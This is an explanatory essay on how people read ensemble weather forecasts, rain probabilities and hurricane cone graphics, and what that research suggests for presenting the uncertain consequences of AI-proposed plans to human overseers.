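# What research on reading ensemble weather forecasts implies for showing people the predicted consequences of AI plans

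## Ensemble forecasts and the ways they are drawn

An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts of the same situation, made by running one model many times with varied inputs or by running several models. Weather services have produced ensembles routinely since 1992 because a single forecast doesn't show how reliable it is. An ensemble of fifty maps is too much to show in a television bulletin, so forecasters convey the uncertainty through bundles of lines, shaded probabilities and, for hurricanes, a widening cone. Researchers have spent decades studying how people read and misread these pictures. A similar problem now arises when AI systems propose plans with uncertain consequences to people who must approve or refuse them.

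### Why one forecast is not enough

A weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, called the analysis, and calculates step by step how that state will change. The estimate comes from observations, which never capture the whole atmosphere exactly. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that small errors in the starting state grow, so two slightly different states can develop into quite different weather under the same physical laws. Nobody can tell which of the many nearly identical starting states is the true one.

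Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, used existing forecasts to measure the speed of this growth. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) issued a new ten-day forecast every day, so each date had an analysis, a forecast from one day earlier, a forecast from two days earlier, and so on. Each pair gave two slightly different versions of the same atmosphere. Using data from 100 days in the winter of 1980–81, Lorenz tracked how the gap within each pair widened, comparing the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly five and a half kilometres up. Small errors doubled in about 2.4 days. Earlier studies, mostly with cruder models, had estimated five, four and three days.

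Suppose the analysis is wrong by 10 metres on average and the error doubles every 2.4 days. After 4.8 days it is 40 metres, and after 9.6 days it would be 160. Real errors never get that far, because two forecasts that have lost all resemblance to each other still differ by only about 110 metres. Lorenz captured the slowdown in one equation, dE/dt = aE − bE², where E is the error, a is the growth rate of small errors and b sets the brake that takes hold as errors get large. With Lorenz's values, the 10-metre error grows like this:

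| Days ahead | Error if doubling never slowed (metres) | Error on Lorenz's curve (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2.4 | 20 | 18 |
| 4.8 | 40 | 31 |
| 7.2 | 80 | 49 |
| 9.6 | 160 | 68 |
| 12 | 320 | 84 |

Using better instruments to halve the starting error to 5 metres would shift the figures down by about one row, so this expensive improvement would add only 2.4 days. Lorenz doubted that forecasters could gain even that much, because squall lines and thunderstorms are too small for the observing network to capture in detail. Errors at that scale double in hours or less, and within a day or so they also degrade the forecast of larger weather patterns.

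Meteorologists long put the resulting limit on detailed forecasts at about two weeks, but that figure is now in dispute. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, searched for the starting states that would have given GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, its best forecasts of 2020. Using these states cut the average error at ten days by 86%, but a working forecaster could not find them in advance because the search relies on knowing what the weather turned out to be. There is also some doubt about how far results from such models apply to the real atmosphere. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that none of the AI models they tested reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way, and some showed no fundamental limit at all. Everyday forecasts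 have smaller errors than in 1982, but Magnusson (2026), in *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)*, applied Lorenz's method to recent ECMWF forecasts and found considerable errors remaining in conditions near the ground.

### How an ensemble is made

Since no one knows the atmosphere's true starting state, forecasters run the model from many plausible ones. The set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each forecast is a member. ECMWF's main ensemble has 51 members and reaches 15 days ahead. One member, the control, uses the best estimate of the starting state and the unaltered model. The other 50 start from slightly different states and use slightly different versions of the model.

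The changes to the starting state are about as large as the errors that observations might contain. *Introduction to Ensemble Prediction*, a training text for forecasters, compares one altered starting state with the control. Over most of the map the pressure heights differ by only 10 to 20 metres, but off the US West Coast, where data are sparse, they differ by up to 60 metres. Purely random changes would be a poor choice because the state of ECMWF's model has about a billion dimensions, and 50 random nudges could easily miss the few directions in which errors grow fast. The members would then agree with one another without good reason. ECMWF instead combines alternative analyses, computed from observations with random noise added, with patterns of disturbance that it calculates to grow as much as possible over 48 hours (*IFS Documentation*, 2026).

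Varying the model's physics addresses a separate source of error. Clouds, turbulence and the exchange of heat with the ground involve processes too small for the model's grid, which has a spacing of about 9 kilometres at ECMWF. The model represents these processes with approximate formulas, and ECMWF randomly varies 27 uncertain elements in those formulas from member to member. The choice of formula can change the forecast considerably. In an example from the training text, two runs of an American model started from identical conditions but used different formulas for convection, the rising of warm air that produces showers and storms. One run put heavy rain over coastal South Carolina and Georgia within 36 hours, and the other did not.

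A forecasting centre can also pool several models. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) combines 31 members from its physics-based ensemble with 31 from an AI model, and NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that the combined ensemble consistently outperforms either half. ECMWF also runs an AI ensemble alongside its physics-based one. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* explains that every member of the AI ensemble uses the same learned algorithm, so all the differences between members come from their starting states and from random noise ECMWF adds to the model.

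Spread is how much the members differ from one another at a given time. Forecasters usually measure it as a standard deviation. If five members predict temperatures of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees for tomorrow, the spread is about 1.6 degrees. If they predict 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28, the average is still 20 but the spread is about 6.3 degrees. A small spread ordinarily suggests a more predictable situation, although how well spread tracks the actual error is a separate question.

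All members of an ensemble share their model's mistakes. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, warns forecasters in its *Guidelines on Ensemble Prediction Systems and Forecasting* (2012) that an ensemble inherits its model's systematic biases and cannot represent anything the model cannot. If the model is always too dry, 51 members can agree closely on too little rain.

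Singling out one member as the best forecast is also risky. ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble* tells users to treat the control as just one member of the ensemble, even though it looks like the real forecast with 50 variations around it. The control is more accurate than each of the others when averaged over many forecasts, but on any particular day one of them may do better. A forecaster can't identify the best member by waiting to see which starts well, because a member's performance in the first 12 hours has little bearing on its skill after 48 hours.

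### From members to calibrated probabilities

The simplest way to estimate a probability from an ensemble is to count the members that predict the event. If 10 of 50 members produce gusts above 40 knots at a harbour, the estimated chance is 20%. WMO calls this a useful estimate, not a true probability, because it depends on the model producing strong gusts about as often as the atmosphere does. Forecasters have to check the estimates against what happened in many cases.

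They are checking whether the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If 100 forecasts each give a 20% chance of a gale, about 20 gales should follow. Sixteen or 24 could easily be luck, but 40 would mean the forecasts understate the danger, and 5 would mean they overstate it. A single gale or calm day is almost no evidence either way. To correct its forecasts, ECMWF runs its current model on dates from the past 20 years, for which the outcomes are known.

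A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on one day in five, a forecaster who gave a 20% chance of rain every morning would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help people tell which days were more likely to be wet. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* therefore also calls for sharpness, which means that the range of predicted outcomes should be as narrow as possible while the probabilities stay calibrated.

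### The displays

A spaghetti plot draws each member as its own line. On a weather map the lines are contours. The forecaster picks one value, such as a pressure height of 5,640 metres, and plots each member's contour for that value. Tightly packed lines mean that the members agree. A tangle usually means that they disagree, but ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products* points out that where pressure hardly varies from place to place, a trivial difference can move a contour a long way, so a tangle can also appear in highly predictable weather. In hurricane forecasting, each line is a possible track of the storm's centre rather than a contour.

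A plume chart shows the forecast for one place over time, with a line for each ensemble member's temperature, rainfall or wind. The lines begin close together and usually fan out. ECMWF slides compare two such charts of London temperatures, one starting on 26 June 1994 and the other on 26 June 1995, to show that predictability changes from one occasion to the next.

A probability map colours each location by the share of members in which some event happens there, such as gusts above 40 knots. Forecasters can also map combinations of events, such as strong wind with high waves, by counting only the members in which both occur.

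Forecasters could also average the members and draw a single map. The average scores better than the control on most standard measures, but it can be badly misleading. If every member contains a violent storm but each puts it somewhere different, the averaged map shows a broad, shallow depression with light winds, which no member predicted. ECMWF tells forecasters to look at the individual members or the probabilities alongside the average.

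*Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) describes a basic choice in designing hurricane maps. A designer can plot the ensemble members or use a summary display, which shows statistics of the possible outcomes, such as a median and a band. Scientists often work with the members, while public presentations more commonly use summaries. A summary is easier to take in but can hide that the members fall into two separate groups.

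The best-known summary display is the cone, the US National Hurricane Center's outline of where a storm's centre will probably travel. It is narrow at the storm's present position and wider further ahead. The National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* explains that the width comes from the errors of the agency's own forecasts over five earlier years, not from how much today's models disagree, as many viewers would naturally assume. The agency uses the same widths for every storm in an ocean basin for a whole season, so the cone does not widen when the current models disagree or narrow when they agree. *2021 "Cone of Uncertainty" Update & Refresher* (2021) illustrates this with Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017, whose cones had identical dimensions although the storms took different paths.

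In *Predicting Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Errors using a Probabilistic Neural Network*, Fernandez, Barnes and colleagues (2025) warn that publishing the ensemble alongside the official forecast could cause considerable confusion, for example if the official forecast put landfall in Miami but most ensemble members went further north. They instead propose a neural network that estimates the uncertainty of each official forecast from the circumstances of the particular storm, including how far the main models differ. They found that it gave better estimates than the centre's current methods.

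### The question for AI plans

Suppose an AI system proposes to move a hospital's patient records to a new database over a weekend. This proposal is a plan, a course of action the system would carry out if allowed. The plan's predicted consequences are its possible outcomes, with any probabilities the forecaster assigns to them. They might include a clean transfer, a day without access to records, or the permanent loss of some records. The overseer is the person with the authority to approve, change or stop the plan.

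The overseer is in a similar position to a county official looking at a hurricane map. Both must make a decision when the outcome is uncertain and waiting has drawbacks, and both rely on a picture that someone else designed. The picture could show a single most likely result, a list of separate scenarios, a band around a median or just a percentage, and weather forecasting has a counterpart to each.

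Research on weather forecasts is useful here because there is a lot of it and it concerns real decisions. Officials consult hurricane displays when they decide whether to order an evacuation and where to send emergency crews, and residents consult them when they decide whether to leave. This research applies only by analogy to the question of how to show the predicted consequences of an AI system's plan so that the overseer understands the uncertainty well enough to decide. Only studies of people supervising AI systems address that question directly.

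## What a stated probability refers to

People disagree about what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" is 30% of. The official US definition, given in the National Weather Service's *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?*, is the likelihood that at least 0.01 inch of rain or melted snow will fall at any given point during a specified period, which can last from 1 to 12 hours. For a person at home, it is the chance of measurable rain at their home. A higher figure doesn't mean heavier rain, and a one-minute shower could be enough for a 100% forecast to be correct.

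Many people read the figure in other ways. Some think rain will fall over 30% of the area, some that it will last for 30% of the day, and a few that 30% of forecasters expect it. Only about half the population knows what a 20% chance of rain means, according to the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009).

The area reading is an understandable mistake, because coverage is part of the calculation. The weather website AlabamaWX gives the formula as PoP = C × A, where C is the forecaster's confidence that rain will fall somewhere in the area and A is the share of the area that would get wet if it did. If showers are certain and will wet 30% of the area, the probability is 1 × 0.3, or 30%. If a front has a 50% chance of arriving and would wet 60% of the area, the probability is 0.5 × 0.6, which is also 30%. The area reading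 fits the showers but not the front, which will wet either 60% of the area or none of it.

### The event and the number

By the 1970s some American meteorologists wanted to drop percentages from public forecasts because surveys showed that people misread them. *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) argued that those surveys had tested only whether people knew which event the forecast described. A person could be wrong about the event and still understand the percentage.

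They gave a questionnaire to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, mostly college students. One question offered four meanings for a 30% forecast. Only 39% chose the right one, a 30% chance of measurable rain at any particular point, such as the respondent's house, while 56% chose a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area. This mistake makes people underestimate their own risk, since rain somewhere in the area is usually more likely than rain at one address. With the front described above, the chance of rain somewhere is 50%, but a reader who takes the published 30% as the regional figure will assume that the chance at home is below 30%.

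People understood the number better. When asked what a 20% forecast meant, 65% chose the correct answer, that the odds were 8 to 2 against rain. Another 21% thought that rain would fall on exactly two of ten such occasions, which is nearly right. For an 80% forecast, 90% were correct, but this question was easy because the correct option on half the questionnaires, "There is an 80% chance of precipitation", repeated the forecast. On the other half, the correct option was a 20% chance of no precipitation, and 87% of those respondents chose it.

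Using words instead of a percentage didn't make the event clearer. When the forecast was "precipitation is likely today", 28% identified the right event, compared with 39% for the percentage forecast, a difference that could be due to chance. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the amount of confusion varied. Among 236 people in four other cities who completed trial versions of the questionnaire, 51% chose the reading about a single point and 43% the reading about the whole area. But in those trials too, people understood the number better than the event.

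Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, surveyed 750 people in five cities with different histories of probability forecasting. Respondents chose among three meanings of the forecast: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. The researchers counted the last as correct.

| City | Respondents | Rain probabilities in the mass media | Chose "days like tomorrow" |
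|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | Since 1965 | About two thirds |
| Amsterdam | 117 | Since 1975 | A fifth to a third |
| Berlin | 219 | Since the late 1980s | A fifth to a third |
| Milan | 203 | Only on the internet | A fifth to a third |
| Athens | 108 | None | A fifth to a third |

In all four European cities, the most common answer was "30% of the time". Respondents who had lived with the forecasts for more of their lives were more likely to choose the correct answer, "days", but the correlation was only 0.2. Some official explanations were also confusing. The Dutch weather institute's website explained a 10–30% chance as "almost none" and "almost nowhere", mixing likelihood with coverage. A table from the National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, similarly pairs 30–50% with "scattered" and 60–70% with "numerous".

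Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the confusion to a missing reference class, the group of cases over which a percentage is counted. They describe a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters, and neither side noticed the misunderstanding.

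The Weather Service warns that the probability does not indicate how often rain fell in the past with the same weather pattern. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the answer that counted as correct in this survey, because making a forecast is separate from checking it. A forecaster doesn't have to get the 30% by looking up similar days, but finding out whether such forecasts are calibrated requires collecting many of them and counting how often rain followed. Gigerenzer and colleagues therefore suggested telling the public that when meteorologists make this prediction, at least a trace of rain falls in 3 out of 10 cases, and that the percentage does not refer to how long, where or how much it rains.

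The percentages in these surveys depend heavily on which answers people could choose from. Murphy's most popular wrong answer, rain somewhere in the area, was not among the three choices in the five-city survey, and only 3% of the Oregon respondents chose each of the time and area readings that were popular in Europe. The misreadings also had little effect on when people would take an umbrella. On average, those who chose "days" would take one at a 56% chance of rain, compared with 54% for "time" and 51% for "region".

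### The deterministic construal error

People expect some error in a forecast even when it doesn't state its uncertainty. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) cites a survey of the US public, published by Morss, Demuth and Lazo in 2008, as evidence that Americans do not expect a forecast to come true exactly, even when it gives a single value. People also correctly expect forecasts for later days to be less certain, but they lack a good estimate of how large the error might be. In experiments reported in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013), participants who saw only a single temperature expected a wider range of outcomes than those who also saw a realistic range.

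The same experiments revealed a more serious problem, which is that people who know forecasts are uncertain can still fail to recognise a picture of that uncertainty. The deterministic construal error is reading a display of uncertainty as a statement of one definite quantity. Someone who takes a 30% chance of rain to mean rain for 30% of the day makes this error, because they treat the rain as certain and the 30% as its duration.

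Savelli and Joslyn used brackets to show 80% intervals, ranges that should contain the actual temperature 80% of the time. For example, if the best forecast for tomorrow's daytime high is 41°F and the interval runs from 38°F to 44°F, the bracket has 41 in the middle and 38 and 44 at its ends. All three numbers are possible values of the daytime high, but 36% of participants read the upper end of such a bracket as the day's high and the lower end as the night's low, even though a prominent key defined each number. The researchers discovered this when they asked for the most likely high and some participants gave the upper end. The mistake also led to worse decisions about whether to issue heat or freeze warnings.

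They then tried to fix the picture by drawing the bracket with broken lines, replacing it with a bar whose ends faded out, turning it around, and moving the key inside it. In another version they added a line connecting the day's high to the night's low, so that nobody would need to look for them in the bracket. People kept making the error at about the same rate. Some made it even when the forecast gave one temperature with a plus-or-minus figure, although they had to add or subtract to reach the wrong answer.

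*Corrigendum* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2022) gives the wording of the text-only forecast as "80% chance that the daytime high will be between 38F and 44F". With this version, 94% of participants identified the high and low correctly, so at most 6% made the error, compared with 36% for the original bracket. Participants also made equally good decisions with the text. This result concerns a single range at one place, and a sentence can't replace a map when people need to compare many places.

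Other remedies have had mixed results. For rain, Joslyn and Savelli report that fewer people made the error when the forecast gave both outcomes, as in "70% chance of rain and 30% chance of no rain". A stated chance of no rain is hard to reconcile with the idea that rain is certain. In a later experiment with the temperature bracket, people made fewer errors after using it once, but having an experimenter read the key aloud beforehand did not help. Joslyn and Savelli suspect that viewers decide what a picture means almost at once and then see no reason to study the key. Weather websites often show the day's high and low together, so participants already had an interpretation that was simpler than a range of possible outcomes.

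Expertise does not fully prevent these misreadings. Joslyn and Savelli describe a study in which a third of professional forecasters looked at a map of the probability of rain and thought stronger colours meant more rain. In another, almost half of a group that included emergency and water managers read grey areas on a climate map as a forecast of normal temperatures, although grey showed the probability of near-normal temperatures. Many experiments could not have detected such errors because the researchers told participants at the start that the display showed uncertainty. A better test begins by asking people what they think the display means.

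### Words and percentages

Forecasters can use words such as "likely" instead of numbers, but readers attach very different probabilities to those words. In research that Joslyn and Savelli review, people's interpretations of "likely" ranged from 50% to 99%. "Possible" has two common meanings, one near 5% and the other near 55%. In the Birmingham office's table, "likely" means a 60–70% probability of rain, and no expression of uncertainty is used at 80% or above. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 95% is therefore much more confident than the forecaster, and could not tell this from the forecast. The US National Academies criticised "slight chance", "chance" and "likely" for the same reason.

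A percentage gives the probability of an event but doesn't specify the event. Most of Murphy's respondents understood 20% and 80% but not what event a 30% forecast referred to. In experiments, people have generally made better decisions when forecasts included percentages.

Most people say they want numbers in weather forecasts. Eicher, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Experimental Probabilistic Intensity Forecast Products for Landfalling Tropical Cyclones*, asked 616 Florida residents whether they preferred weather predictions in percentages or words. About 34% always preferred percentages, 55% preferred some combination, and 11% always preferred words. But the same research shows that adding probabilities to a forecast does not necessarily help people understand it better.

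### Probabilities on a hurricane graphic

The National Hurricane Center's cone graphic shows a storm's forecast strength with letters, such as H for hurricane, but without probabilities. The agency developed prototypes with a map and a table showing how likely the storm was to make landfall on different stretches of coast and how strong it might be there. Every prototype included the "strongest reasonable" intensity, which the storm has a 10% chance of exceeding. Longer tables also gave the probabilities of several strengths.

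Eicher and colleagues randomly assigned 1,058 Florida residents to see the cone or one of four prototypes for the same storm, then asked them four factual questions. Cone viewers averaged 1.91 correct answers and prototype viewers between 1.88 and 2.00, a difference well within what chance would produce. But prototype viewers were better at identifying the strongest reasonable intensity, while cone viewers were better at identifying the expected intensity, which none of the graphics stated directly. Some people who saw the longer tables complained that there were too many numbers.

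For a second survey, of the 616 residents, the researchers added the most likely intensity at landfall and coloured the tables to match the map. Viewers of the short table now averaged about 2.5 correct answers out of four, compared with 1.9 for viewers of the cone. Part of this advantage arose because one question asked for the strongest reasonable intensity, which the cone does not show. Still, the result suggests that a few well-chosen figures can help where a fuller table overwhelms most readers. But among the third of residents who rated their numerical skill highest, viewers of the long table without a cone averaged 3.1, compared with 2.0 for viewers of the cone.

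People's ratings of their own understanding were misleading in the second survey. The cone had the highest average for self-rated understanding but the lowest for correct answers. Eicher and colleagues attribute the confidence to familiarity, since the cone has been used for more than twenty years.

### A "12% chance of failure"

Suppose the AI system at the hospital proposes an update to the patient-records software and reports a 12% chance of failure. Even an overseer who understands 12% perfectly can't tell from this what might happen, and the possibilities call for different responses:

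| What "failure" could mean | A reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The update produces any error, however minor | Go ahead and have someone check the error log |
| Staff cannot open records for at least an hour | Choose a quiet night and print the most urgent records |
| The hospital permanently loses at least one record | Refuse until someone has tested the backup |

Suppose that 12 of 100 earlier updates had some error, including three that caused an outage and one that lost data. The system could truthfully report a 12% chance of failure, but an overseer who took "failure" to mean lost data would overestimate that risk twelvefold. If all 12 had lost data, the system could issue the same report, and an overseer who took "failure" to mean a minor error might approve a dangerous plan.

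The period matters as well, because a 12% chance of an outage in the first week is different from a 12% chance over a year. If the risk stayed at 12% every week and outages in different weeks were independent, the chance of at least one outage in four weeks would be 1 − 0.88⁴, or about 40%.

The probability also depends on the comparison group. The system might have counted failures among all software updates, among updates at this hospital, or among simulated runs of this plan. It might also have made 100 separate predictions, 12 of which were "failure", much like the idea that three out of ten meteorologists expect rain. These groups could have very different failure rates, and a record of small, routine updates would be a poor guide to replacing the whole database.

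By analogy with the rain surveys, some overseers might also make the deterministic construal error, taking the figure to mean that 12% of the records will fail to load or that the system will be down for 12% of the weekend, nearly six hours. The surveys can't show how common such mistakes would be among people who supervise AI systems, but they indicate what a clearer statement should contain, for example: "In 12 of the last 100 updates of this size at this hospital, staff could not open patient records for at least an hour during the first week. In the other 88, this did not happen." The temperature experiments are a reason to put these details in the sentence itself, since more than a third of participants misread the bracket even with the definitions right beside it.

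## Cones and what their boundaries mean

A hurricane cone, like the temperature bracket, shows a range of possible outcomes with a firm edge. But the cone is drawn on a map, where a firm edge usually marks a physical boundary, such as a coastline or the limit of a flood. Viewers have to know that the cone's edge marks a probability, and what that probability refers to.

### Building the cone

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center predict where a storm's centre will be at set times up to 120 hours ahead, and later measure how far off each prediction was. For the 2026 cone, they took the errors from 2021 to 2025 and found the distance within which two thirds of them fell at each forecast time. For three-day forecasts in the Atlantic, that distance was 95 nautical miles (about 109 miles). For each new forecast, they draw a circle of that radius around the predicted three-day position,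 add circles for the other times, and trace the cone around all of them.

| Hours ahead | Circle radius in 2026, Atlantic (nautical miles) | Circle radius in 2026, eastern and central North Pacific (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 | 25 |
| 24 | 39 | 37 |
| 48 | 62 | 56 |
| 72 | 95 | 78 |
| 96 | 134 | 106 |
| 120 | 200 | 138 |

Most of these circles are 3 to 8% smaller than in 2025, because the agency's recent forecasts had smaller errors. When the cone first appeared in 2002, each circle's radius was the average error over ten years. The agency switched to the two-thirds rule in 2007.

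If future forecasts are about as accurate as those of the past five years, the storm's centre will lie outside any given circle one time in three. That figure applies to each circle at its forecast time, not to the whole cone. Suppose a storm moving at 10 knots follows the forecast track exactly but runs 12 hours late. At 72 hours it is 120 nautical miles behind its predicted position, outside the circle's 95-mile radius but still on the cone's centre line.

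The two-thirds chance applies to the cone as a whole, so any one place inside it has a smaller chance of a direct hit. Even specialists can get this wrong. Padilla and colleagues wrote that locations inside the boundary have a 66% likelihood of being struck by the storm's centre. Suppose the cone covers 190 nautical miles of straight coast, split evenly among 19 towns, and the centre has a two-thirds chance of coming ashore somewhere along it. If all the towns are equally exposed, each has a 3.5% chance of being the landfall point. If each had a 66% chance, a single storm would have to make about 13 landfalls on average.

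The cone also leaves out the storm's size, because it shows only where the centre is likely to go. A large hurricane can follow the forecast track exactly and still flood a town outside the cone.

### The line and the edge

Misreadings of the cone became a public controversy in 2004, when four hurricanes struck Florida in two months. *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) examined how people had understood the cone, using interviews with television meteorologists, 101 newspaper articles, a government survey and comments sent in by the public. At the time, a thin black line down the middle of the cone marked the forecast track. For 30 hours, the line for Hurricane Charley ran through Tampa Bay. At 2 p.m. on 13 August it shifted south, and less than two hours later Charley came ashore at Punta Gorda, about 70 miles south of Tampa,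 with winds of 145 mph.

Punta Gorda's county had been inside the cone for four days and under a hurricane warning for 24 hours. The agency's director, Max Mayfield, called the forecast "very good". But many residents had evidently been watching the line. Eastern Research Group's *Final Literature Review Summary Report* (2019), written for a US weather service project on the cone, describes interviews with about 100 people around Punta Gorda and Fort Myers. More than 90% said they had heard that the hurricane would hit Tampa and did not realise until too late that it could affect them.

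In the most exposed zones, 53% of residents around Tampa Bay evacuated, compared with 31% on the coast further south where Charley struck. About half of the southern residents who stayed said they would have left if the storm had appeared to be coming straight at them. This fits the idea that the line misled people, but Broad and colleagues don't claim that it caused anyone to stay. Evacuation also depends on official orders, transport, housing, pets and past experience, and people interviewed after a disaster may give reasons they only thought of later.

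After the season the weather service asked the public to choose among the existing graphic, a version without the line, and a version that used coloured circles. Of 962 people who replied, 540 preferred the existing graphic, 201 the circles and 121 the version without the line. The respondents had chosen to take part and probably already followed the agency's website, so the vote is weak evidence of what Floridians in general prefer. It also didn't measure how well people understood the graphics. Some people thought the alternatives showed a larger cone, although all three cones were identical. One person said they mentally joined the dots into a line when they looked at the version without one.

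The agency made the line optional in 2007 and hid it by default in 2009. Yet a weather service review of Hurricane Matthew, published in 2017, found that officials and the public were still focusing on it. There is also some evidence in the line's favour. In an experiment by Meyer and colleagues, described by ERG, people followed an approaching hurricane from a simulated living room, where they could consult television, radio, newspapers and the internet. Those whose maps included the line prepared more than those who saw only the cone, even if they lived far from the predicted track.

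Without the line, the border is the most conspicuous part of the cone. The main danger is then the containment effect, the tendency to treat places just inside a drawn boundary as at risk and places just outside it as safe. People may think that the storm's centre can't leave the cone, or that its wind and water can't, and someone who avoids the first mistake could still make the second.

The largest survey of these beliefs is by Evans, Broad and colleagues, in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty” Graphic* (2022). In 2019 they showed 2,847 Floridians a cone graphic with the storm's name and date removed and asked true-or-false questions about it. All the statements below are false. The dotted part of the cone covered days four and five.

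| Statement | Respondents who got it wrong |
|---|---|
| The graphic shows the size of the storm | 44% |
| The graphic shows where damage will occur | 40% |
| The cone shows all possible paths of the storm's centre | 48% |
| Areas outside the cone are not predicted to be damaged | 48% |
| The dotted area shows the storm at its largest | 58% |
| The dotted area shows where heavy rain will fall | 46% |

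Only 18% answered all four questions about the cone correctly, which is not much better than the 6% or so expected from guessing. People who guess whether a single statement is true will be wrong about half the time. A 48% error rate on whether storms stay inside the cone could therefore mean that most Floridians had no clear idea what its edge meant, rather than that 48% firmly believed storms stay inside it. Either would be a problem for officials who hope people will act on the map.

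The sample also didn't represent Florida's population well. The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them $1.05 each. Sixty percent were under 35, and 54% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 30% of Floridians. Black, Hispanic and foreign-born residents were under-represented. Some respondents may not have been paying attention, since 29% ranked a hurricane warning as the alert that would worry them least.

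Better-educated respondents gave fewer correct answers to the questions about the whole graphic and the dotted area, while older and richer respondents gave more. Evans and colleagues were surprised by the result for education and do not report how strong the relationship was. With so many respondents, even a slight tendency can be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that education makes people worse at reading the map.

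Professional experience doesn't always prevent people from misreading the cone either. Eastern Research Group's *Support for the Cone of Uncertainty Social and Behavioral Science Research Project* (2020) surveyed 509 decision-makers in shipping, transport, energy and tourism, nearly two thirds of whom had more than 20 years' experience. Some respondents in every sector thought that the cone showed all possible tracks, or that its size reflected how uncertain the forecast was for that particular storm. Respondents whose organisations had suffered badly in an earlier hurricane were more likely to know that damage can occur outside the cone.

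But the 2019 review cites work by Wu and colleagues showing that people do realise hurricanes may leave the forecast track, or even the cone. The share of people who make the containment error probably depends on whether researchers ask them to judge a statement about the cone or to estimate the risk at particular places.

### Width read as size

The cone gets wider because forecasts get less certain further ahead, but many viewers think the storm is growing. This misreading makes people expect a bigger storm where the cone is wide, and perhaps a smaller one where it is narrow, close to the storm's present position. It can lead to different decisions from the containment effect, which gives false comfort to people outside the edge.

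Broad and colleagues quote a 2006 book on protecting boats from storms that made this error. It told readers that the wider cone shows the area the whole storm is expected to cover and the narrower cone shows the area of the strongest winds. The two cones actually covered different periods, three days and five days.

In 2016, Ruginski and colleagues tested the effect of the shape by showing people one of five displays of the same hurricane forecasts: a cone with a centre line, a cone without one, a cone shaded by probability, a single average track, or an ensemble of tracks. Participants then estimated the damage at a given location. Those who saw any of the three cones expected more damage at places along the middle that the storm would reach later, while those who saw the ensemble expected less damage at the later places. Padilla and colleagues point out that a higher damage estimate could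 mean that people thought the storm would be larger, stronger or both.

Padilla's team therefore asked about size and strength separately. In their first experiment, 179 students at the University of Utah saw either a cone or an ensemble of tracks on a map of the Gulf Coast, with a red dot marking an oil rig. The students learned the storm's current size or wind speed and had to assume it would hit the rig. They then chose its size on arrival from nine circles, each 30% larger than the last, or its wind speed from nine gauges. Neither display gave any information about future size or strength, so the researchers treated "no change" as the accurate answer.

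At the middle of the forecast, cone viewers increased the storm's size by 0.69 of a step more than ensemble viewers did, a difference of about 20% in diameter. They also increased its strength by 0.85 of a gauge more. Afterwards, 70% of cone viewers agreed that the display showed the hurricane getting larger over time, compared with 39% of ensemble viewers. The cone's widening means that forecasters are becoming less certain about the path, but only 39% of cone viewers agreed that the display showed this, compared with 53% of ensemble viewers.

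The ensemble reduced the misreading but didn't eliminate it. People may make this mistake less often on their own than in the experiment, where they were asked to find the storm's future size using a picture that didn't show it. Only 3% of these students had been through a hurricane. Still, both groups did the same task, so the difference between them must come from the displays. The Florida survey also suggests that people who live with hurricanes are confused about size too.

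### Whether redesign or explanation helps

If the hard edge causes the containment effect, designers could try removing it. *Exploring the Impact of Visualization Design on Non-Expert Interpretation* (Millet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) compared the standard cone with two redesigns. One replaced the black outline and white interior with an even grey blur and added short instructions for reading the cone. The other used three bands of grey, darkest in the middle, to show a 33%, 50% and 67% chance of containing the storm's centre. It had a longer explanation and put the official watches and warnings on separate maps.

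Forty-three university students, most of whom already knew the cone, used each design to judge nine real storms. For each storm, they divided chips worth 100 points among eight compass directions according to how likely they thought the storm was to go each way. The researchers compared the answers with those of three experienced meteorologists and added up the differences, so a lower score meant closer agreement. For example, if the experts put 50 points on north and 50 on north-east, a student who put 70 and 30 would score 40.

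The standard cone averaged 41.4, the banded version 43.2 and the blurred version 45.7. Only the difference between the blurred version and the standard cone was statistically significant, and it favoured the standard cone. Students said the grey was too pale to see well. In interviews, some took the blurred edge to mean the warning was less urgent, but a few said the bands removed a false sense of security.

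These results are discouraging for the two designs, but they don't show that a soft edge fails to reduce the containment effect. The score measured whether students agreed with experts about the storm's direction, not whether they thought a town outside the cone was safe or the storm was growing. Each redesign changed the colours, legend and text as well as the edge, so a harmful change could have cancelled out a useful one.

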